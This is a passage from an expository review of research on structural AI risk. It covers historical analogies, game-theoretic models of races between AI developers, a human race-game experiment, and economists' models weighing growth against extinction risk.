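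If a country has four submarines at sea and its rival has an independent 50% chance of tracking each one, the rival's chance of tracking all four is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If AI raises the chance for each submarine to 95%, the chance of tracking all four rises to about 81%. In a crisis, the country that owns the submarines might then escalate early for fear of losing its weapons, even if it did not want war. The resulting war might not involve any AI systems. Zwetsloot and Dafoe called the scenario illustrative and said it remained to be seen how plausible it was.

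Existing pressures can also change how people build and use AI. They gave the Uber crash as an example of commercial pressure and added that the problem is harder between countries, because no regulator has authority over all of them.

### Railways and the First World War

Their historical example was the outbreak of the First World War. European armies planned to travel to the front by rail, and the schedules interlocked so tightly that governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent interpretation, this helped turn a crisis into a general war. A government that waited risked facing an enemy already in position, so each had reason to mobilise as a precaution, and doing so alarmed the others. The trains ran as intended, and on this account most of the governments were trying to defend themselves.

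Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledged that historians and political scientists still debate how much the railways mattered. In the 1960s, the British historian A. J. P. Taylor gave the best-known version of the railway argument, while the German historian Fritz Fischer argued that Germany's leaders had been willing to risk a war to make their country dominant in Europe. On Taylor's account, 1914 is a good example of structural risk, but on Fischer's it looks more like misuse, because people with aggressive aims used the railways to pursue them.

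Armies also relied on railways during the Balkan crisis of 1912–13, which didn't become a general war, so the timetables can't be the whole explanation. Zwetsloot and Dafoe needed only the weaker claim that a technology can contribute to a disaster while working as intended. The railway example makes that claim plausible, but it can't do much to confirm it because the example is disputed.

### Security dilemmas, attack and defence, and agreements between rivals

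International relations scholars describe states as living in anarchy, meaning that a state that fears its neighbour has no equivalent of the police to call. In *AI Governance*, a chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, Dafoe explains how anarchy produces a security dilemma, in which each state arms itself to feel safer and makes its rivals feel less safe. He counts $2 trillion a year in military spending and some 2,000 nuclear warheads on high alert among the consequences of anarchy.

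Autonomous weapons could create a security dilemma. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quoted Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who expected the United States to build such weapons only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed". If officials in a rival country reason the same way, each side may start building because it expects the other to. Both would then accept a risk of accidents that neither would have chosen alone.

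The danger of a security dilemma depends partly on the offence-defence balance, meaning how hard it is to attack successfully compared with defending. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attackers have the advantage and nobody can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. A state then has a reason to strike first, and it can't reassure its rivals by buying only defensive weapons.

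Many analysts worry that AI will help hackers more than defenders. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought such an advantage would give states more reason to break into one another's networks in advance and to escalate quickly in a crisis. The British institute's tests on simulated networks can't show whether attackers will gain more, because nobody was defending those networks. Attackers and defenders can use the same model to find a weakness, so the balance depends on who finds it first and how long repairs take.

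Scholars in the field have also studied how states manage to cooperate when no authority can make them keep their promises. Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, a research agenda with the same title as his later chapter, suggested that an agreement on AI would be more likely under six conditions:

- The parties have a great deal to gain from an agreement, or to lose without one.
- They otherwise trust each other.
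- They agree on what would count as compliance.
- They can check compliance easily, publicly and quickly.
- They would lose little if another party broke the agreement.
- They have little other incentive to break it.

Dafoe thought AI compared badly with other fields on the last four conditions, though he hoped technical work would make compliance easier to check. He was more optimistic about the first, provided governments came to see unrestricted racing as a threat to human existence, and about trust, because China and the West were then on fairly good terms by the standards of past arms races. But trust weakened within a few years. In the Handbook chapter, he described American restrictions on China's access to chipmaking equipment and growing political scrutiny of joint research.

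The chapter also explains that compliance is difficult to check because an inspection has to reveal enough to reassure a rival but not enough to help it attack.

### Scholars who came before the essay

The 2019 essay can't have brought Dafoe and Zwetsloot, who wrote it, into AI. Before 2016 Dafoe was a professor at Yale, where, according to Oxford Martin School's *Allan Dafoe*, he studied peace between great powers, including reputation and honour as motives for war. He then became the founding director of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), one of the first groups to study what progress in AI meant for policy. GovAI says it was founded at Yale in 2016. It became an academic centre at Oxford in 2018 and left in 2021 to become an independent non-profit. Zwetsloot was a doctoral student in political science at Yale when the essay came out.

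Dafoe and Zwetsloot had also invited colleagues to work on AI before the essay. Dafoe drafted his agenda in July 2017 and published the first full version in August 2018. In it he complained that scholars were paying negligible attention to AI, asked for expertise in international relations, domestic politics and national security, and listed historical case studies among the methods he wanted. In 2018, Zwetsloot compiled GovAI's reading list *Artificial Intelligence and International Security*. One of its three intended audiences was people from international relations who wanted to work on AI. In a University of Oxford profile, Dafoe said that GovAI had brought together "political scientists, philosophers, physicists, engineers, lawyers, and more".

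These scholars' earlier interests explain their careers well. Someone who had spent years studying the causes of war between great powers could study an AI race without changing the question much. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who has written with Dafoe, is a similar case. He studies how past technological revolutions affected the rise and fall of great powers and what this implies for US-China competition, according to *Jeffrey Ding*, a profile from CISAC, an international security centre at Stanford.

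Funding and ideas from outside the discipline may help explain why the work began when it did, since earlier interests do not. Dafoe wrote in 2018 that he focused on extreme risks because his readers were scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who prioritized them, including many effective altruists. In their essay, he and Zwetsloot thanked OpenAI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for institutional support. Zwetsloot was also a research fellow at Georgetown, where a large philanthropic grant was funding CSET, a new think tank.

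The ideas behind the structural framing may still have affected whom GovAI recruited in 2018, before the essay introduced the word "structural" for them. In the 2018 agenda, Dafoe described the risks of AI as negative externalities, the economists' term for harm to people other than those responsible. He also listed nuclear instability, oligopoly and races that sacrifice safety, all of which fit the later definition of structural risk.

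### What the essay added

The most obvious contribution was the term "structural risk". In the Handbook chapter, Dafoe cites the essay when he applies the term to a race for advanced AI. He then extends the idea from safety to anything that reduces a competitor's performance. Firms and states might give up privacy or equality for the same reason they give up safety, a process he calls value erosion.

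AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course on AI risk, put the essay on its reading list, and at least one reader has said they first learned the term there. Another course gave its students a copy of the Handbook chapter in autumn 2025. Whittlestone and her co-author took many of their clarifications of the term from a talk by Zwetsloot. One of the two co-authors later decided that the categories mostly introduced "unnecessary/confusing abstraction", and that it was enough to remember that harm can come from bad intentions, incompetence, incentives or a mixture of them.

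People who write about AI risk also cite the essay, as in Schuett's legal analysis and *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025). These citations show that the term spread among people already working on AI risk, but not that it brought anyone new to the subject.

*Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) found that research on structural risk remained limited, with notable exceptions in strategic weapons and deterrence and in rapid social change. International relations scholars would probably have studied AI's effect on deterrence under any label, so the deterrence research is weak evidence that the essay drew them to the subject.

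Zwetsloot and Dafoe had hoped the term "structural risks" would bring these risks more attention, but it may have helped some researchers set them aside. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) includes structural risks as one of four areas but concentrates on misuse and misalignment, partly on the grounds that structural risks are a much bigger category and each one often needs its own approach. That choice is defensible for a technical strategy, and some of the technical work would also help with structural risks.

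Historians seem to have been the hardest group to attract. Zwetsloot and Dafoe specifically invited them, but political scientists such as Dafoe and Ding have made many of the historical comparisons. GovAI's current description of its expertise mentions economics, US-China relations and forecasting, but not history. One organisation's description is weak evidence about a whole profession, though historians would have had more reason to expect a welcome at GovAI than anywhere else.

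### What historical comparison can establish

In a careful historical comparison, a scholar identifies the mechanism that seems to have produced a past outcome and checks whether the same conditions hold for AI. The check matters most, because two technologies can look alike and still differ in those conditions. The table lists six differences between nuclear weapons and military AI, which Dafoe's chapter takes from his 2021 study with Zaidi.

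| | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian and military uses | Easier to separate | Harder to separate |
| Value outside the military | Lower | Much higher |
| Where the technology is | In fewer hands | Spread more widely around the world |
| The danger | Easier to understand | Harder to understand |
| Checking and control | Tests are visible, and fuel and centrifuges are choke points | Cyber weapons are hard to observe, and computer chips have many civilian uses |
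| Gains from further development | Level off once a state can reliably retaliate | May continue, which gives rivals a reason to keep racing |

All six differences suggest that AI will be harder to control than nuclear weapons. Anyone who reasons from nuclear weapons and adjusts for these differences will therefore be pessimistic about controlling AI, especially since the first plan for international control of nuclear weapons, the American Baruch Plan of 1946, failed. Dafoe told the Journal of International Affairs that such cases might have "limited transferability", because AI involves different countries and companies and broader interests.

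Whether scholars expect limits on autonomous weapons to last can depend on which historical case they start from. Kilian points out that all sides considered unrestricted submarine warfare unthinkable before the First World War, but all adopted it once Germany had. He concludes that new abilities and strong incentives can quickly change what people consider permissible, and his example suggests that limits on autonomous weapons would collapse. Dafoe notes in his chapter that a taboo has helped to prevent the use of nuclear weapons since 1945, which suggests that such limits have a chance.

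Historical comparisons also depend on the period chosen. People who doubt that competition will erode human values point out that life has improved over the long run, despite centuries of military and economic rivalry. Dafoe replies that life did not obviously improve after the invention of farming. He suggests that industrial machinery helped ordinary people by making their labour more valuable, and that AI could have the opposite effect if it replaces their labour. This is a persuasive reason not to extrapolate from the last two centuries, but it doesn't show that AI will reverse the trend. That depends on how much labour AI replaces, which is a question for economists.

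Comparisons can't supply probabilities either, because there are too few cases. Suppose a historian found ten crises similar to a future confrontation over AI, one of which had led to war. The estimated risk would be 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from less than 1% to about 45%. Even that calculation assumes the crises were independent and that the historian didn't choose them because one had ended in war.

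It is also hard to say when a comparison has failed. Dafoe recalls that in the late 1920s some military analysts expected unstoppable bombers to drop poison gas on cities and transform warfare. He writes that they were wrong about the timing and the weapon but right about the strategic logic of the nuclear age that followed. If a forecast can be wrong about both the date and the mechanism and still count as right, very few warnings about future weapons could ever count as mistaken.

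Defenders of the method can reply that the alternatives are worse. Nobody can run a controlled trial of war between great powers, and waiting for data on wars caused by AI would mean failing to prevent them. Officials already draw a historical comparison when they talk about an AI arms race, and scholars can at least make it explicit and correct it. In his 2018 agenda, Dafoe asked how each historical analogy fails, and in the chapter he objects that "arms" is mostly the wrong word, because the rivalry is largely about supply chains, industry, science and prestige. He also asks readers to treat many of his claims about AI's effects as hypotheses.

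This is a good defence of using history to find mechanisms that deserve attention. An official who understands the problem of second-strike forces knows to ask about submarine tracking, however likely war is. It is a weaker defence of using history to rank dangers. Kilian argues that the interaction of technology and society, including geopolitical races, is a more pressing and near-term challenge to international security than bad actors and accidents. Historical examples can show that such dynamics are possible, but not that they are more urgent than an attack with a biological weapon.

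### Technical detail, inequality and unilateral remedies

Whether AI threatens submarines depends on how noisy the sea is, how many sensors a navy can deploy and how well a model can recognise a submarine in the data, none of which can be learned from a comparison with 1914. Zwetsloot and Dafoe recognised this problem and said that social scientists would have to work closely with technical experts. Dafoe also devoted one of the three parts of his 2018 agenda to technical questions, though an official can't learn from a list of questions which scenarios are realistic.

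Inequality within countries received less attention than rivalry between them. In a two-sentence section of his agenda on inequality and forms of government, Dafoe recommends reviewing the existing research. In a longer section, he predicts that AI will widen the gap between rich and poor, displace middle-class jobs and reduce the share of income that goes to workers. He considered questions of domestic politics generally less relevant if AI with human-level general abilities arrived within ten years. In the Handbook chapter, he names inequality first among the risks but gives more space to great powers.

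The concepts themselves contribute to the imbalance. In its simplest form, the security dilemma treats a state as a single actor that wants to be safe. An analysis based only on the security dilemma would count a policy as a success if it made a country safer from its rivals, even if many of its citizens lost their jobs or privacy.

Remedies that one company or state could adopt alone also get rather little attention. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought that when a situation encourages risky behaviour, coordinated change is often the most effective remedy and sometimes the only one. This is convincing when there are many competitors, like the 20 hikers on the slope, but much less so when a handful of companies lead the field. Uber restored its second operator without waiting for an agreement with other firms, and a state could keep AI out of its own nuclear command systems whatever its rivals did.

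In the Handbook chapter, Dafoe suggests that leaders who better understand the danger of a race may unilaterally drop out of it. A rival may respond by becoming more ambitious or aggressive, but in the models he cites the overall risk usually still falls. How much one developer's restraint would reduce the risk depends on how many rivals it has and how close behind they are, and the comparison with the railways of 1914 is of little help in judging either.

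## Formal models of races between AI developers

Game theorists work out how much one developer's restraint would reduce the danger by writing down what each competitor wants, knows and can do, and then calculating what follows. Economists had been modelling races between firms since the 1970s, but in their patent-race models a firm's haste endangers nobody else. Fudenberg and Koh point out in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) that in newer models, research exposes all competitors to a common disaster.

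In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman turned the claim that competition erodes safety into a formal model. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published the paper as a technical report more than five years before Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote about structural risk.

### Racing to the Precipice

Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. The model uses six symbols:

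- **n** is the number of teams.
- **c** is a team's capability, its skill at building AI. Chance sets it somewhere between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely.
- **µ** is the highest possible capability. When µ is large, skill matters more than risk-taking.
- **s** is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- **e** is enmity, or how much each team minds another team winning.
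- **Δ** is the leader's advantage, the gap in capability between the best team and the second best.

Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability c minus its level of precaution s. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if another team's does, and 0 after a disaster. A team doesn't care who wins when e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

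Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.1, both know these numbers, and e = 0.5. If the leader takes full precautions, its score is 0.5. The second team can beat that score by choosing a safety level just under 0.6, which gives it a payoff of nearly 0.6. Letting the leader win would give it only 0.5, so it chooses the lower safety level and wins, and the chance of disaster is about 40%.

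The leader can prevent this by cutting its own precautions to 0.8, which raises its score to 0.7. To win, the second team would now have to cut its precautions below 0.4, which would give it a payoff of just under 0.4. Letting the leader win gives it 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so it has no reason to overtake. The chance of disaster is then 20%. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own.

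More generally, the second team stops trying to overtake when s − Δ = s(1 − e). The leader's safety is therefore Δ/e, capped at 1. The table shows the resulting chance of disaster.

| Leader's advantage (Δ) | e = 0.25 | e = 0.5 | e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 0% | 40% |

A bigger lead or less enmity makes the race safer. The example also suggests that restraint by the leader can raise or lower the risk, depending on its form. If the leader stays in the race but insists on full precautions, the risk doubles from 20% to 40%, because a less careful team wins. If the leader drops out, the second team has no rival and can take full precautions, so the risk falls to zero. With three or more teams, the remaining ones would still be racing one another.

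Additional teams usually increase the danger. If µ = 2, e = 1 and nobody knows anyone's capability, two teams both choose complete safety, but five teams choose a safety level of only 0.4.

### Why knowing a rival's position can raise the danger

Armstrong and colleagues compared three situations that differ in what the teams know. For two teams and µ = 2, their equations give these average chances of disaster:

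| What each team knows | e = 0.5 | e = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 19% | 33% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 23% | 42% |

A team that knows nothing gains little by cutting safety. With e = 0.5, cutting safety from 1 to 0.9 raises its chance of winning by about 5 percentage points, which adds 0.025 to its expected payoff. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and those wins now carry an extra 10% risk, which subtracts 0.05. A team that knows it is barely ahead has more reason to cut safety, because a small cut may decide the race.

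More information can also lower the risk in this model. If skill matters little and the teams don't much mind losing (µ = 0.5 and e = 0.2), the chance of disaster is 72% when each team knows only its own capability and 35% when both capabilities are public. Weak teams take large risks when they don't know their rivals' capabilities, but when capabilities are public, a lead of only 0.2 is enough for the leader to take full precautions.

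Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, changed the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their model, luck also matters, and a parameter m, called decisiveness, sets how much a lead in the score improves a team's chance:

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−m × lead))

A competitor with a lead of 0.4 wins about 60% of the time when m, the decisiveness of the race, is 1, and about 92% of the time when m is 6. Public information is more dangerous than private information only when the race is highly decisive. In the plotted case, which has high enmity, public information becomes the more dangerous of the two at about m = 6. Below that, competitors who discover they are close have less to gain from a small cut in safety.

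They illustrate the argument with historical races. American officials learned from the public launch of Sputnik that the Soviet Union was close, and they hurried their own satellite, though this is a better example of hurry than of shared danger. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and did not set off a race. Such cases help explain the model but don't really test it, since there is only one for each combination of gap and secrecy.

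### When safety research makes developers bolder

Seat belts may lead some drivers to go faster, which offsets part of the protection. Economists call this risk compensation. Trager, Stafford, Emery-Xu, Dafoe and Paolo Bova modelled it for AI as a tradeoff between safety and performance, in which a developer that accepts more risk can build a more capable system. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains that a breakthrough makes every system safer at a given level of performance, but developers may respond by choosing higher performance to beat their rivals.

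In a simplified example, two equally matched companies each choose between a cautious AI system, with a 5% chance of causing a disaster if it wins, and a powerful one, with a 20% chance. Choosing the powerful system against a cautious rival raises a company's chance of winning from 50% to 55%. If only a safe win is worth anything, the cautious system is worth 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 and the powerful one 0.55 × 0.8 = 0.44, so both companies choose the cautious system.

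Researchers then halve the powerful system's risk to 10%. That system is now worth 0.55 × 0.9 = 0.495, so both companies switch to it.

| Risk of the powerful system | Both companies choose | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Cautious | 5% |
| 10% | Powerful | 10% |
| 3% | Powerful | 3% |

The research has doubled the chance of disaster. It has also left both companies worse off, because each still wins half the time but with a riskier system. Neither can go back to being cautious alone, because a cautious company would win only 45% of the time against a powerful rival. A larger breakthrough that cut the risk to 3% would have made everyone safer.

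The example easily produces a sudden jump in risk because developers choose between only two systems. Modeling Cooperation considers a net increase in risk highly unlikely in practice, because it depends on restrictive assumptions about how the breakthrough works and how the race is decided. More plausibly, developers offset part or all of the benefit. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* allows for both a reduced benefit and a net increase in risk when competitors are not yet using the riskiest technology.

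Risk compensation therefore requires developers who are holding back for the sake of safety and could build something more capable if they stopped. Developers who already build the most capable system they can have no extra performance to gain, so safety research simply reduces the risk. This leads to the odd conclusion that small safety improvements may do most good when developers care least about safety. (If the research also helps them build more capable systems, some compensation returns.)

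*Notes on risk compensation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests a real example. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it more reliable, and may have made companies comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would have. One reader replied that developers were not showing "meaningful restraint", in which case there was nothing to compensate. To settle this, we'd need to know what companies would have released without the safety research, which is hard to observe from outside.

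### Models in which firms hold back

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its safety level once. Fudenberg and Koh let two firms change speed at any time, so each can respond to the other. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible when the more capable firm gets ahead of that research.

Suppose two firms' profits grow by 4% a year if both race at full speed and by 2% if both keep pace with safety research. If getting ahead of safety research carries a constant annual risk of disaster, the firms earn less on average by both racing than by both keeping pace once that risk exceeds 2%. But one firm may still gain by racing while the other holds back, so a risk above 2% doesn't guarantee that both will hold back.

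Fudenberg and Koh find that firms race when risk is low. When risk is high, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. At intermediate risk, both are equilibria, so each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. The firms in the model care only about profits. If they also cared about harm to the public, restraint would be easier to sustain.

In this model, secrecy makes it more tempting for a firm to break the pace, because it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. A team in the 2013 model mostly uses knowledge of a rival's position to decide how far to cut its precautions, while a firm in this model can also use it to respond when a rival speeds up. For officials deciding whether companies should disclose their unreleased AI models, the later model seems more realistic, because companies can keep adjusting their plans.

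Other recent models give less reassuring results. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, no matter how large the potential catastrophe. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that once there are more than a certain number of firms, all of them race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. They also find that dividing the same resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed.

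Each of these results follows from its own assumptions, so they don't contradict one another. A proof that firms with certain aims and options will race doesn't show that OpenAI or Anthropic has those aims and options. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the assumptions, arguing that racing carries more risk and less benefit than its supporters think and makes rivals more likely to race, so racing may not be in a country's own interest. In the 2013 model, a lead of 0.4 can mean anything from no risk to a 60% risk, depending on e, and nobody has a reliable measure of e for an AI company. The percentages are therefore useful for comparing situations within a model, but not as forecasts.

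### An experiment with human players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited participants online, paired them as rival companies and analysed the choices of 338 people. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved the player 1.5 steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round.

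The player who was ahead at the end won a prize but could lose everything, with a probability that depended on how often they had chosen "unsafe". With a maximum risk of 60%, a winner who had chosen "unsafe" in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

Neither of the main predictions the researchers registered in advance was confirmed. People chose "unsafe" about as often with a maximum risk of 60% as with 90%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that when two players were level and a participant had just played safe, the odds of the participant choosing "unsafe" next were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just chosen "unsafe". Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but that result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses.

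The copying result is decent evidence that caution can break down between competitors. The result about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests, and the paper warns against reading either result as cause and effect. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much risk people would have taken without one. The risk also fell only on the player who took it, whereas the central worry about AI is harm to everyone. The participants had no company, investors or safety staff to answer to. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) repeats the game with language models as the players and finds that they use more extreme strategies than people do, which is a reason not to substitute language models for human participants.

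Evidence from real developers is suggestive but open to more than one explanation. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* cites safety researchers, some from OpenAI, who resigned in 2024 over concerns that commercial deadlines were taking precedence over safety. That fits a race, but a company without close rivals might also hurry to please its investors. Fudenberg and Koh begin with Dario Amodei's September 2026 call to slow frontier AI development, which the heads of several rival companies supported. Their support fits a model in which firms prefer to pace together, but it is much easier for a company to endorse a slowdown than to carry one out.

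### Who wrote the models

Race models first appeared in *AI & Society*, which published Armstrong and colleagues' paper in 2016. Emery-Xu and two colleagues published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, and two of the three worked in university departments of economics and political science. GovAI lists the web app on safety and performance on its *Political Science and International Relations* page. Computer scientists developed another branch, in which players imitate successful strategies. It includes *To regulate or not* (2019) and *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), which later appeared in *Scientific Reports*.

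By 2026 prominent economists and political economists had taken up the subject. Fudenberg is at MIT and Koh at Columbia. According to UChicago Harris (2026), Bueno de Mesquita is dean of the University of Chicago's public policy school, where Dziuda also teaches, and Polborn is at Vanderbilt. The National Bureau of Economic Research, an American economics network, issued their working paper. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) applies a race model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in September 2026.

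The structural label can't explain the 2013 model, which came from people already concerned with catastrophic risk. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Shulman worked on it while he was a research fellow there. The structural framing more plausibly influenced later authors. Dafoe co-wrote several of the models, and Fudenberg and Koh cite his essay with Zwetsloot and thank him for helpful conversations. But Fudenberg had co-written a model of patent races in 1983, so he already had the interest and the method. Their paper presents the industry's debate about slowing down as its motivation and explains why the question matters without the term "structural risk".

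## Growth models and employment data from economists

Other economists besides Fudenberg had also started early, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe recognised this when they exempted economists from their complaint about social scientists. They also took some of their examples of structural harm from existing research on the economy. AI could lead to monopoly if it favours big companies, and to job losses if it makes replacing workers with machines more attractive. On these topics the structural framing only renamed existing work, but it could still have drawn economists to parts of AI risk outside their usual subject, such as human extinction, which some of them took up later.

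### From the 2017 conference to transformative AI

The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) held its first conference on the economics of AI in 2017 and published a book from it in 2019. Most of the papers were about how narrow systems, which do one task well, would affect firms, markets and growth. But some contributors were already considering more extreme possibilities. In a chapter on inequality, Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz examined when worker-replacing technology leaves people worse off and how taxes could compensate them, and they ended by speculating about superhuman machines. Daniel Kahneman, co-author of the disease experiment that Entman cited, told the conference he thought there was little people could do that computers would not eventually do.

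By September 2025, when the NBER held a conference on transformative AI at Stanford, the extreme case had become the starting assumption. In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek write that Brynjolfsson asked contributors to "suspend disbelief" and assume something like Dario Amodei's "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning millions of AI systems, each at least as capable as the brightest people in almost every field and 10 to 100 times faster. The sixteen resulting studies cover subjects from tax to the purpose people find in work.

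Several economists give reasons to expect less upheaval than the assignment suggests. Benjamin Jones argues that physical experiments, regulatory approval and slow adoption would hold back even unlimited machine intelligence. If half the time on a research project is spent thinking and half on experiments, infinitely fast thinking only doubles the project's speed.

*A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) sets out nine "Grand Challenges". Seven are familiar topics in economics or close to them: growth, innovation, income distribution, geoeconomics (economic rivalry between states), information flows, human well-being and the transition to the new economy. The other two, decision-making power and safety risks, overlap with what catastrophic-risk researchers study.

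The editors attribute the change of subject to the arrival of large language models and AI agents since the 2019 book. They don't mention accident, misuse or structural risk as categories. The NBER programme behind the conference is supported by the Sloan Foundation and Microsoft, neither of which mainly funds catastrophic-risk research. New AI models therefore seem to explain the timing better than framing or grants do, at least for the group as a whole.

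### How much extinction risk growth is worth

Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who studies growth, went furthest from his profession's usual subjects. According to the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), he began with rough calculations because he was curious about developers who promoted AI while warning that it could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He had already published a paper in 2016 on whether societies should slow growth when new technologies put lives at risk. He also drew directly on catastrophic-risk research. He cites Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, two philosophers of existential risk, and thanks Tom Davidson, who had written about explosive growth for Open Philanthropy, a large funder of such research.

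Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, starts with a society that can use advanced AI for as many years as it likes. Consumption per person grows at a rate g while the AI runs, but each year carries a risk δ that it kills everyone. After T years:

consumption = today's consumption × e^(gT)

chance of survival = e^(−δT)

The society chooses T to make the chance of survival multiplied by the utility of consumption, u(c), as large as possible. Death counts as zero. One more year of AI raises consumption by g but puts everything at risk with probability δ, so Jones needs a way to compare a year of life with a year's consumption. He uses the ratio

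v = u(c) ÷ (c × u′(c))

where u′(c) is the utility of one more dollar. American figures of about $250,000 for a year of life and $40,000 for a year's consumption put v at roughly 6. The society should stop when δ × v = g, or equivalently when v reaches g/δ.

If g is 10% and δ is 1%, the AI should run until v has risen from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

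When γ = 1, utility is 6 + ln c, with today's consumption set at 1. Every doubling of consumption adds 0.69 to utility, however rich people already are. In this case v equals utility, so it reaches 10 when consumption has grown 55-fold (ln c = 4). That takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction during that time is 33%.

When γ = 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption. The first doubling of consumption adds 0.5 and the second adds 0.25, and utility can never exceed 7. In this case v = 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%. That takes four and a half years, and the chance of extinction over that time is about 4%.

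Jones sets v at 6 for both societies, so they value life today equally and disagree only about how much better it is to be very rich than comfortable. The answer is also sensitive to the annual risk. If δ is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ falls to 5, which is below today's v of 6, and neither society should use the AI at all.

In a second version, the society faces a one-time risk of extinction when it adopts AI. If it doesn't adopt AI, ordinary growth of 2% a year continues. The table shows the largest risk the society would accept.

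| | 10% annual growth | Infinite consumption | 10% annual growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

The 7.1% for infinite consumption comes from comparing utility with and without the gamble. With γ = 2, infinite consumption raises utility from 6 to 7. Ordinary growth would eventually provide much of that gain anyway, giving an average utility of 6.5 after discounting the future. The gamble is therefore worth taking only if the risk is below 1 − 6.5/7, or about 7.1%.

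The last column differs because longer lives don't lose their value as people get richer. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year on top of a death rate of 1%, which makes an endless stream of life worth 1/0.02 = 50 years. If AI halves the death rate, the stream is worth 1/0.015, or about 67 years. A society would accept a 25% risk of extinction for that gain alone. Caring more about the distant future lowers the acceptable risk without the medical gains, but raises it further with them, because future generations would live longer too.

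Jones calls his values of δ "completely made up" and offers the model as a way to see which assumptions matter. He leans towards γ of 2 or more, partly because lower values imply that infinite consumption justifies any risk short of certain extinction, which he finds unappealing. This is a reasonable moral judgement rather than a measurement. People's saving and insurance decisions give some evidence about γ, but nobody has had to choose whether to risk everyone's life for a 55-fold rise in consumption.

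The model also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person's risk is the same. Many people would disagree, because extinction also prevents all later generations. The model also leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs* adds that option and, with corrected code from August 2025, finds that a pause is sometimes the best choice.

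A more basic difficulty is the assumption that society can decide collectively, which *Modifying Jones' AI Dilemma Model* calls "a big if". In some of the race models, firms continue even though all would be better off holding back. Jones also assumes that everyone has the same consumption, so his model leaves out cases where some people bear the risk while others collect the profit.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) took AI development as given and asked what its safety is worth. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. In his baseline calculation, optimal spending on reducing the risk is 15.8% of GDP a year for a decade, even if people care nothing about future generations. Across simulations with varied assumptions, optimal spending averaged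 more than 8% of GDP.

These numbers depend on a guess about how much spending would reduce the risk. In the baseline, spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of the extinction risk, and no amount of spending could remove more than half. No data exist to check this. Still, Jones finds that spending at least 1% of GDP is justified in most of the cases he considers, and the exceptions mostly combine a low risk with ineffective spending. The case for spending much more than the world does now looks fairly strong to anyone who accepts a risk near 1%.

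Joshua Gans, another economist and co-editor of the 2019 NBER book, wrote a post about whether superintelligent AI would kill everyone. He centred the discussion on Jones's paper and titled the post *I think we will be ok*.

### Workers' bargaining power and concentrated control

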